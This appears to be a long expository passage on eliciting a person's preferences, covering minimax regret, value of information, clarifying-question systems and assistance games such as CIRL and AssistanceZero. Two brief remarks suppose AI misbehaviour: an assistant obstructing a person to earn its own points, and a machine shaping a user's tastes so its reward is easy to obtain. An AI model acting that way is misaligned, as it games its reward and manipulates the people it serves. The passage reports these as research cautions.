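Worst-case rules are most useful when an adviser has very little evidence about how common different preferences are. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities*, recommend minimax regret for this situation. The rule also guarantees that if the shopper buys an apple, she misses out on at most 0.25, whichever candidate is right. An adviser who averages over the candidates with a badly chosen probability may expose her to a larger loss.

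Maximin is often too cautious. Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on randomly generated MDPs whose true rewards they knew, and the minimax-regret policies lost far less than the maximin ones. Maximin can also produce ties. Suppose the adviser adds a third candidate for days when the shopper has a cold and either fruit is worth only 0.1 to her. Both fruits now have the same worst case, so they tie under maximin. Their largest regrets don't change, because on those days it doesn't matter which fruit she eats.

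Neither rule avoids the scale problem. Doubling the utilities under the candidate in which she loves bananas raises the apple's largest regret to 0.5, so minimax regret chooses the banana. Maximin needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 0.4 to both fruits' utilities under the other candidate would leave her preferences and the regrets unchanged, but it would raise the banana's worst case to 0.7, above the apple's 0.65, so maximin would choose the banana.

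Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose an apple is worth 0.62. Its largest regret is 0.28 and the banana's is 0.32, so the adviser should buy the apple. Then the shop starts selling banana cake, worth 0.98 if she loves bananas and 0.1 if she doesn't. The apple's largest regret rises to 0.36, because she would miss out on the cake if she loves bananas. The banana's stays at 0.32 and the cake's is 0.52, so he should now buy the banana. Averaging and maximin don't have this problem.

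The guarantee also covers only the candidates in the set. If the adviser includes a remote possibility that a banana would be as bad as no lunch, the banana's largest regret rises to 0.65, and that one unlikely candidate can determine what he buys. If he leaves it out, the guarantee may be false. Deciding which candidates are too unlikely to include requires the kind of judgement about probability that he was trying to avoid.

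Ignoring good evidence can lead to large losses. Suppose he buys lunch for 1,000 shoppers and knows that 800 of them love bananas, but can't tell which ones. Giving everyone an apple yields 800 × 0.25 = 200 less total utility than giving each shopper their best choice, whereas giving everyone a banana yields only 200 × 0.35 = 70 less. Regan and Boutilier mention that Leonard Savage, who first suggested minimax regret, didn't endorse it.

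Regret is also harder to justify for someone whose preferences are truly incomplete. The adviser calculates regret as if one candidate were right and the shopper might later discover which. If she has no ranking of apples and bananas, she has nothing to discover, and neither choice is a mistake.

An adviser who can't give an exact probability may still be able to give a range. The banana has the higher average whenever the chance that she loves bananas is above 58%, so if he is confident that the chance is between 60% and 90%, he should buy the banana. If he can say only that it is between 50% and 80%, he can apply minimax regret to the averages. The apple's average could be as much as 0.13 below the banana's (at 80%), while the banana's could be at most 0.05 below the apple's (at 50%), so he should still buy the banana.

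## Which questions to ask about someone's preferences

An adviser with several candidate utility functions can often ask a question that rules some of them out. For example, a helper buying lunch for a colleague could ask her whether she likes bananas. But asking takes up her time, so the helper has to decide whether her answer would be worth the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

If the helper doesn't ask, he should buy his colleague an apple, which is worth 0.65 to her. If he could first learn for certain whether a banana is worth 0.9 or 0.3 to her, her lunch would be worth 0.775 on average, so learning her taste is worth 0.775 − 0.65 = 0.125. A free slice of banana would raise the value of the shopper's lunch in the same way.

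This is the value of information, the expected gain in decision quality from learning something before choosing. For a question q with possible answers a, it is

VOI(q) = Σ_a P(a) max_d EU(d | a) − max_d EU(d)

where d runs over the possible decisions.

Her answer may not be reliable. Suppose he asks which fruit she wants while she is busy, and her answer is as noisy as her choice from the fruit bowl, with a β of 4. There is a 46% chance that she says "banana", in which case he should buy one, with an expected value of 0.772. Otherwise he should buy an apple. Her answer is worth

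0.464 × 0.772 + 0.536 × 0.65 − 0.65 = 0.057

which is less than half the value of a certain answer. If the interruption costs her more than 0.057, he shouldn't ask.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what he buys. Suppose the shop also sells cherries, and he thinks they are equally likely to be worth 0.6 or 0.1 to her. He would never buy them, because an apple is better in both cases. Asking about cherries is therefore worth nothing, even though a reliable answer would remove as much uncertainty as one about bananas.

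### An interview about prenatal tests

Chajewska, Koller and Parr used the value of information to shorten interviews with pregnant women, because few women would sit through standard gambles for every outcome in the model.

Chajewska and colleagues estimate a prior distribution from the utility functions of earlier patients. If the utilities of different outcomes are related, an answer about one also changes the estimates for the others. Their program finds the plan that is best for the average utilities. It then draws many utility functions from the distribution, finds the best plan for each, and calculates how much a patient with that utility function would lose by following the current plan instead. If the average loss is below a limit set in advance, the program recommends the current plan and stops.

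Otherwise it looks for the most valuable question. Each question is a single standard gamble with a chance s of the best outcome, and her choice shows whether her utility for the outcome compared with the gamble is above or below s. The program discards the utility functions that contradict her answer, recomputes the best plan, and repeats. The next question is often about a different outcome, because the program doesn't need to find her exact indifference point.

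The lunch helper can choose a question in the same way. Suppose he thinks a banana's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Chajewska and her colleagues proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable s is always a point where two plans are equally good. Here that point is 0.65, the utility of an apple. There is a 42% chance that the banana's utility is higher, in which case it averages 0.775, or 0.125 more than an apple's, so the question is worth 0.417 × 0.125 = 0.052. Asking about 0.8 instead would be worth only 0.033. Once she answers the question about 0.65, he knows which fruit to buy, although he may not know whether a banana is worth 0.7 or 0.9 to her.

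The researchers tested their program on 51 utility functions from an earlier study of women considering prenatal tests. They estimated the prior from four fifths of these and tested the program on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on all of them. With a loose limit on the expected loss, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss from its recommendations was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter limit, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. No interview took more than 16 questions.

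A few women would have done much worse than average. The largest loss was 0.28 with the loose limit and 0.087 with the strict one. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, which made it less likely to stop too early. But the answers came from stored utility functions, so the test didn't include women who were tired or contradicted themselves.

### Looking more than one question ahead

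The program evaluates each question as if it were the last, which can make it stop too soon. Suppose the busy colleague says "apple". The helper now thinks there is a 25% chance that she loves bananas. If he asked again and she said "banana", the chance would rise only to 55%. That is below the 58% he needs to prefer the banana, so he would still buy an apple, and one more question is worth nothing.

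But if she said "banana" twice in a row, the chance would rise to 82% and he should buy one. The possibility of two such answers is worth 0.023 if her errors are independent. If each question costs her 0.01, he should ask again, and then ask once more only if she says "banana".

This can happen even when every answer is reliable. Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes, which we can think of as dishes. Six of them stand in a circle. A diner loves two neighbouring ones, but her waiter doesn't know which two. The dishes she loves are worth about 0.95 to her and the other four about 0.05. The waiter can bring her the seventh dish, worth about 0.75, or toss a coin to choose between two neighbouring dishes in the circle.

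If he asks about one dish and she says she loves it, two pairs are still possible. Tossing a coin between the dishes in one of these pairs is worth 0.95 if he has the right pair and 0.5 if he has the wrong one, for an average of 0.725. The seventh dish is worth 0.75, so he should still bring it, and no single question is worth asking. But he can always find the right pair with three well-chosen questions, which raises the value of her meal from 0.75 to 0.95. If each question lowered that value by 0.02, the figure Boutilier used, the questions would lower it by at most 0.06.

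Boutilier's solution was to treat the whole interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which doesn't change. The program's actions are its questions and its final decisions, and her answers are its observations. If P is the current distribution over utility functions and c(q) is the cost of question q, the value of continuing in the best way is

V(P) = max{ max_d EU(d, P), max_q [−c(q) + γ Σ_a P(a | q) V(P_a)] }

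where P_a is the distribution after answer a. The program can either make a decision now or ask a question and continue from P_a. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of later questions that it makes worth asking.

The equation is very hard to solve exactly because there are infinitely many possible distributions and standard gambles, so Boutilier approximated V before the interview. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, most of the calculation took about 3.3 hours, and the two sides of the equation then differed by about 2.5% on average. During an interview, the program could choose its next action in a few hundredths of a second, but it sometimes got stuck in a loop or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation wasn't close enough. He described these results as preliminary.

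### Choosing questions to reduce regret

An adviser with no prior can use minimax regret, which means choosing the decision whose largest possible loss is smallest. In Wang and Boutilier's program, each answer to a standard gamble raises the lower limit or reduces the upper limit on one outcome's utility. The program keeps asking until the largest regret of its best decision is acceptably low. Wang and Boutilier compared several ways of choosing the next question.

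Suppose an apple is worth 0.65 to the colleague, and the helper knows only that a banana and a mango are each worth between 0.3 and 0.9. He should buy the apple, whose largest possible regret is 0.25. One rule for choosing a question is to pick the one whose less helpful answer reduces this regret the most, but here no question guarantees a reduction. If he asks about bananas and she says that one is worth less than some threshold, a mango could still be worth 0.9, so the apple's largest possible regret is still 0.25. The same is true if he asks about mangoes. A helper who follows this rule would therefore ask nothing.

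He could instead take a simple average of the improvements from the two answers. If she says that a banana is worth more than s, and s is above 0.65, he should buy the banana, and his largest possible regret is then 0.9 − s. The improvement from this answer is greatest when s is 0.9, so he would ask whether a banana is worth more than 0.9. He already knows that it isn't, so her answer would teach him nothing and he would choose the same question again.

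Wang and Boutilier's best method weights each improvement by the probability of the answer, treating all utilities within the limits as equally likely. The helper would then ask whether a banana is worth more than 0.775. There is a 21% chance that she says yes, which would halve the largest regret to 0.125. The method uses this prior only to choose questions. If the prior is wrong, he may have to ask more questions, but the limit on his regret is still correct.

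They tested the methods in a simulated auction of three goods, with 27 possible combinations of bids and 40 randomly chosen utility functions. The weighted method brought the average guaranteed regret below 0.1 within 20 questions. The actual loss fell below 0.1 after five questions and was close to zero after 20. With the simple average, the guaranteed regret was still 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than choosing questions at random. The method based on the less helpful answer always stopped after five questions or fewer, with an average actual loss of 0.3.

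A good prior helped considerably. In simulations of travellers with similar tastes choosing flights from Toronto to San Francisco, the program found the best flight for every traveller within four questions when its prior roughly matched those tastes.

Hines (2011) warns in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* that minimax regret, the guaranteed upper limit on regret, sometimes overstates the actual regret by as much as ten times. An adviser who keeps asking questions until that limit is reassuringly low may therefore continue long after finding the best option.

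### When answers mislead

Wang and Boutilier's program and Chajewska's both treat every answer as correct, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out a person's true utility function. Chajewska and her colleagues write that people need training to answer standard gambles, and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers. Mistakes are most common when the gamble is close to a person's indifference point. In their tests, the thresholds their program chose were on average 0.21 away from that point, which should make the questions easier.

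Boutilier's program allows for mistakes by assuming that a fixed percentage of answers are wrong. Suppose the colleague gives the wrong answer 10% of the time when the helper asks whether a banana is worth more than 0.65. The question is then worth 0.037 instead of 0.052. If she says yes, there is still a 13% chance that an apple would be better. A fixed percentage is a rough approximation because people make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

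The order of the questions can also affect the answers. A doctor looking for a patient's indifference point may lower the chance of a cure in small steps, alternate between high and low chances, or keep halving the range. Chajewska and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Lenert and others that found the final utilities depend on the sequence. If the first gamble biases all of a patient's later answers in the same direction, more questions will make the doctor more confident but not more accurate.

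Standard gambles also assume that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Hines cites evidence that people systematically depart from this, and shows that the usual questions can then give wrong results. Suppose the colleague treats a 65% chance as if it were 55%, and a banana is worth 0.6 to her. She will choose the banana over a 65% chance of her favourite meal, and the helper will wrongly conclude that the banana is worth more than 0.65. He can avoid this by asking her to compare pairs of gambles with the same probabilities, although he will need to ask a few more questions.

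People may also have a reason to lie. If the helper has to buy the same fruit for two colleagues and chooses the fruit with the higher total utility, each colleague can gain by exaggerating their preference. Boutilier mentions that a seller could use a program like his to increase its profit, in which case customers might want to conceal their preferences.

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to make it in people's interest to say truthfully what something is worth to them. They applied it to selling gambles, but it also works for buying a mug. Suppose a mug is worth $4 to a customer. She names the most she would pay, and then the experimenter draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the price is no higher than the amount she named, she buys the mug at the random price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

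Her answer determines whether she buys the mug, but not what she pays for it. If she names $2 and the price turns out to be $3, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. If she names $6 and the price is $5, she has to pay $1 more than the mug is worth to her. So she can't do better than to name $4, which is what the mug is worth to her.

However, small lies cost her little. If she names $3, she loses only when the price is between $3 and $4, which costs her 5 cents on average. Many people also misunderstand the procedure. In 2014 Timothy Cason and Charles Plott reported that most participants named the wrong price for a card that was worth exactly $2 to them, often as if they expected to receive the price they named. When people price gambles, the procedure can fail even if they understand it. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that someone whose preferences violate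 the independence axiom may do best to name a price other than the gamble's true value to her.

The experimenter also has to be able to carry out the transaction. He can sell someone a mug, but a doctor can't cause a miscarriage to check whether a patient answered honestly. And a reward for honesty doesn't help someone who has no settled preference to report.

### Language models that ask

Language models can ask questions in ordinary words and interpret free-form answers, so an adviser no longer has to phrase every question as a gamble. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes two earlier systems. In GATE, a language model learns what a user wants through open-ended conversation. STaR-GATE trains a model to ask for missing information.

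Language models don't always ask useful questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which leading models tried to learn users' preferences, and 29% of the attempts led to responses that suited the user less well than a generic response. The paper's own system, CAPE, takes an approach similar to Chajewska's. It uses the complete preferences of earlier users to learn which preferences tend to go together, such as a liking for detailed explanations and for worked examples. It then asks a new user five questions and uses Bayes' rule to predict her other preferences from her answers. A language model uses the predictions to write a response.

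The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. They used a scale on which a generic response scores 0% and a response based on the user's full preferences scores 100%. CAPE scored between 77% and 87%, compared with 55% to 76% for a language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions. In the mathematical tests, that model asked every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

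But responses based only on the average preferences of earlier users scored between 72% and 82%. CAPE's five questions therefore added only about four to six percentage points, and most of its success came from knowing what people usually want. Choosing the questions carefully instead of at random saved about one question per user.

CAPE chooses the questions that would most reduce uncertainty, rather than those that would most improve the response. It could therefore make the same mistake as a helper who asks about cherries he would never buy. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that partly avoids this problem when it asks people about their values. It chooses the question that would give the most information about the specific answers it has to predict, and stops when the best remaining question would give too little information compared with the best question at the start.

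*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that estimates the value of information directly. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might want and give each a weight. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much better its response would be after each one. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the time and effort the user would spend reading and answering it.

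On a set of ambiguous questions, a version of REVOIR that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave about equally good answers but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks, where a user might want non-dairy milk or want drinks served first, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Giving a model more time to reason didn't produce the same benefit, because models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

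REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could stop asking too soon in Boutilier's example. The tests of both REVOIR and CAPE also used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included an inattentive simulated user, but neither study shows how well the systems would work with people who change their minds or are influenced by the wording of a question.

Users may also find questions more annoying than a designer expects. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports a study in which people in the United States compared direct answers with follow-up questions. They often preferred direct answers, but were more open to questions when they wanted advice or help with creative work or research. The study was mainly about questions that encourage curiosity, so it gives only indirect evidence about questions meant to discover preferences.

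Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct the mistake. Suppose the helper could learn his colleague's taste for certain by asking, but the interruption would cost her 0.02. Asking is then worth 0.775 − 0.02 = 0.755 in total. If he buys an apple and she can swap it for a banana at a cost of 0.02, she will do so only if she loves bananas. This is worth

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.02) + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.765

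so he should buy the apple without asking. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the answers they received, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods they compared needed more.

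## Planning with a person whose goals are unknown

A colleague who can swap an apple for a banana can act as well as answer questions. If she knows that her helper is watching, she may choose her actions partly to show him what she wants. AI researchers model this situation as a game with two players on the same side. The helper in these models is a machine, so from here on a machine buys the colleague's lunch in our example.

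### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person knows the reward function and a machine doesn't, but both receive the same reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. The game has a set of states, one set of actions for the person and another for the machine, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and both actions. Each step earns a reward

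R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the machine's, and θ is a reward parameter that never changes. Chance picks θ and the starting state at the beginning. Both players know the odds, but only the person sees θ. At each step they see the state, act, and see what the other did. They want the pair of policies with the highest expected discounted total.

Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, in which a machine doesn't know a person's goal. But they treated the person as part of the machine's environment, so she had no reason to teach it anything. Inverse reinforcement learning also leaves out teaching, because it assumes that the machine is watching someone do a task efficiently. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. It would be better to show the robot where the spare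 coffee is and let it ask what the steam button does.

The averaging result doesn't apply to this game. It requires the probability of each history to be the same for every candidate reward function, but here that probability is

P(s₀) × πᴴ(aᴴ₀ | s₀, θ) × πᴿ(aᴿ₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, aᴴ₀, aᴿ₀) × …

and the person's policy πᴴ depends on θ. Everything she does is therefore evidence about her reward function, and the machine can plan to use evidence it doesn't have yet. Averaging becomes correct again once the person leaves and the machine has nothing more to learn.

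If the person's policy is fixed and known, the machine faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and her actions are the observations. Her policy also affects the next state, which depends on both players' actions. The machine needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history.

### Teaching, waiting and asking

Suppose the colleague takes a snack this afternoon from a bowl holding an apple, a banana and a pear, and the machine will buy her lunch tomorrow. An apple is worth 0.65 to her, and the machine gives equal probability to a banana being worth 0.9 or 0.3. The machine knows that a pear is worth 0.95 to her, but the shop doesn't sell pears.

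If she chooses as she would alone, she takes the pear whether or not she loves bananas, so the machine learns nothing and buys an apple. But if she loves bananas, she can take the banana instead. She loses 0.05 today, but a machine that infers from this that she loves bananas will buy her one tomorrow, which gains her 0.25.

| Plan | Total if she loves bananas | Total if she doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
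| She always takes the pear | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| She takes the banana if she loves bananas | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| She takes the pear, and the machine asks at a cost of 0.02 | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.705 |

The machine should also wait for her to choose her snack before it orders lunch, unless the delay would lower the total by more than 0.10. If it orders first, it can only buy an apple, for a total of 1.60. Asking is slightly better than waiting here because she gets to eat the pear, but if a question would lower the total by more than 0.025, the machine should watch her instead. The reward function has no term for teaching or asking, so they are worthwhile only because they lead to a better lunch.

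In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But if the robot expects her to work as she would alone, it will conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, because this reduces the value of her own items by only 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

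In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). At the lower limit, two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth 92 × 51/92 = 51, the same as one of each from her and 50 of each from the robot.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulation. A program playing the person steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. The robot inferred a reward function from the route, using Ziebart's maximum-entropy method, and then had to collect rewards by itself from a random starting point. The expert demonstrations simply maximized reward. The instructive ones maximized

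φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the route τ, and φ_θ is the total that the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with the true reward function. The number η is the weight on teaching. In one case with two valuable areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the instructive demonstration visited both.

Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, and its estimates were more accurate. Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish reward functions with the same best route. No people took part, so the experiment shows only that teaching helps if the teacher knows how the robot learns. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*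 (2018) suggests that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns.

### Learning first or helping straight away

A designer could avoid the game by having the machine learn the reward function first and optimise it afterwards. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this wastes opportunities. A machine baking a pie for someone who is out can make the crust now and ask about the filling when she gets back. If it had to finish learning before it started baking, it would have to either wait for her to return or ask her before she left, when it might ask about fillings that turn out not to be in the cupboard.

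*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a machine that will learn the whole reward function at a known time, and nothing before then. Until that time it can use the average reward. But the state s that it has reached by then is worth

Σ_θ P(θ) V(s | θ)

where V(s | θ) is the most it can achieve from s if θ is right. This is an average of best results, so the machine gains by keeping many different goals within reach, just as the shopper gained by packing both fruits before she had tasted a banana.

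### Why these games are hard to solve

As in Boutilier's interviews, an exact plan has to cover every set of probabilities that the machine might assign to the person's candidate goals. In a game, the person's policy usually isn't given either, so the two players need policies that work well together.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified this second problem with an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the machine which action to take and tells the person which action to take for each possible value of θ. This turns the game into a POMDP whose hidden states are just the pairs (s, θ). But with ten possible values of θ and four actions for each player, the coordinator has 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, sets of instructions to choose from at every step.

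In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided much of this computation by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Given the machine's plan, she can find her best action for each θ separately, which means comparing 40 possibilities instead of a million. The machine still has to plan for every set of probabilities, though, and for years afterwards experiments used small grids and about ten possible goals.

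### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, attempted a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the person can see the plan. Both players gain one point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose one for each mistake.

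The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns in practice games. PPO easily learned to build houses when the plan was visible, but learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden. Many of the assistant's points came from the person's actions, and its own early blocks tended to be wrong. Counting only the assistant's own points helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because it gives the assistant a reason to stop the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

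The new method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. The same kind of search here requires the person's next action and the number of points each of the assistant's actions will earn. Neither is known in advance, so a neural network predicts the person's next action and the probability of each type of block at each location. The network also suggests actions to consider and estimates how many points will follow. If it gives a 60% chance that a wooden block belongs in an empty space, placing one there earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 40%, placing the block would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

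A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house by the end of the game, with about 200 block placements and removals. With the best PPO assistant, the pair completed 74%, and she made 191 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, they completed 80%, and she made 158.

The assistant's performance also depends on whom it practises with. Real people built 80% of the house in ten minutes. Simulated people who only maximized points built almost all of it in that time, and assistants that practised with them did worst. Simulated people who copied recordings of five real players predicted real actions much better, but built only about 40%. The researchers chose a combination that copies the recordings but also searches for good moves, which built 75%.

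Sixteen people then tried the assistant. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced Minecraft player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the experienced player. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others like them.

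This is good evidence that researchers can now solve assistance games of a useful size, although the study was small. It provides less evidence about uncertain preferences, because participants could see the plan on the screen and didn't have to work out what kind of house they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user with a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant had completed it, but they haven't tested this.

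### Guarantees for repeated games

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference θₜ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the person might put a red, blue or green mug on her desk each morning to signal which lunch she wants. The assistant has to learn which lunch to bring for each colour, while she learns which colour gets her which lunch.

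The best they could do with a fixed code, chosen with hindsight, provides the standard of comparison. Their assistance regret is

α × (total reward from the best fixed code) − (total reward they received)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, codes. The researchers found efficient algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In the long run, the players therefore earn on average at least 63% of what the best code would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, given a standard assumption in computer science.

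The algorithms rely on diminishing returns. Being able to order one more dish helps the colleague less if she can already order many. She changes her code rarely, and the machine adapts quickly when she does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds grows like T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on how to signal a new code, the regret grows like √T, so four times as many rounds are enough.

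These guarantees hold only if the machine sees the reward after each round and the person follows her half of the algorithm, which takes far more calculation than choosing a mug.

### Solving a game in one round

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games that a machine can solve quickly and exactly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

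Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 20% and assumes that the person acts as she would alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can put it in either place, so she chooses the side half the time. When the robot sees her put a block at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

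and it puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot is sure that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. It will build the tall shape whatever she does.

But someone who wants the tall shape can always put her block on top without being worse off. If everyone who wants the tall shape does this, a block at the side can only mean that the person wants the wide shape. The researchers' method finds this code by working out how a person would act alone, how a robot that expects this would respond, how a person who anticipates that response would act, and how the robot should then respond to her. They proved that one pass through these steps is enough if every goal gets its own signal and signalling doesn't leave the person worse off. The proof doesn't cover the snack example, because taking the banana leaves the colleague 0.05 worse off.

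### When people don't follow the assumed policy

A code only works if both players use it. If the person in the block example doesn't know the code and wants the tall shape, she will put her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then wrongly build the wide one. With one point for each correct block and minus one for each wrong block, the players average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. The robot that expected her to act as she would alone would average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

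Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true of someone who wants the wide shape, because she can now get it. But the example shows that this control can leave other people worse off if nobody tells them how the robot will interpret their actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to program both players with matching policies, and leave to later research the question of how real people and machines might arrive at them.

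A person may also still be learning her own tastes. Suppose a shopper who has never eaten a banana tries one to find out whether she likes it. A machine that assumes she already knows will take this as evidence that she likes bananas, and with a β of 4 it will buy her another the next day. On average, that banana is worth 0.6 to her, while the fruit she would have chosen without the machine, having learned which she liked better, is worth 0.775. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found the same problem in simulations. Machines that modelled how people learn helped all four types of imperfect learner, but machines that ignored the learning could leave people worse off than no help at all.

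Designers can make the model of the person more realistic, as AssistanceZero did with recordings of real players. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models someone with biased beliefs and an imperfect memory, whom the assistant can help by suggesting an action or reminding her of something she saw earlier. Planning is harder because the assistant must choose among many possible reminders.

### More than one person

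The standard game has one person, who has no reason to mislead a machine that shares her reward. But if the machine serves two people, each may exaggerate their preferences. Suppose the machine must buy the same fruit for Ann and Ben, and it tries to maximize their total utility. Apples are worth 0.65 to each of them, and bananas are worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.45 to Ben, so it should buy apples. But if Ann acts as though bananas were worth 0.9 to her, the machine will buy bananas. She gains 0.05 and Ben loses 0.2.

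Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this case as future work and compare it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which people gain nothing by lying. Even if everyone is honest, the machine needs a common scale for their utilities, and it can't infer one from their choices.

### What if there is no utility function to learn?

An assistance game assumes that the person has a reward function, which the machine has to learn. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that this assumption is a claim about human values presented as a modelling choice. He thinks the philosopher Isaiah Berlin showed it to be false. Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there is no correct rate at which to trade one for the other. If he was right, a machine that moderates online posts could not learn the correct weights for free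 expression and safety from any number of human decisions, because no correct weights exist. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a related objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), and proposed that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role and agreed by the people affected.

A machine that considers only ordinary utility functions can't discover that all of them are wrong. It may only become more confident in a wrong answer, like the helper who saw his colleague grab bananas from a dark bowl.

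One reply is to let each candidate be a set of utility functions, which can represent incomplete preferences. Spizzirri answers that the machine still has to act, so it must weigh the values against each other after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. An arbitrary choice of lunch is harmless, but an arbitrary moderation decision is much harder to defend when it silences one person or endangers another. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a limited task that people monitor, and building a house from a plan is such a task.

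Another approach is to help a person without inferring a reward function. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead increases the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions can influence what happens over the next several steps. This avoids the harm a slightly wrong reward function can do. But people don't always want more influence. A diner may prefer a menu without sweet snacks, for example, even though it offers fewer choices.

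Preferences that people construct when asked about them cause a different problem. The standard game assumes that θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game starts. They proved basic limits on what the players can learn if θ can depend on earlier rounds. If a machine's questions and suggestions help form the colleague's tastes, its actions affect θ. If its reward also depends on the tastes she ends up with, it could earn a high reward by persuading her to like whichever fruit is easiest to buy.

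## Letting a person overrule or switch off the machine

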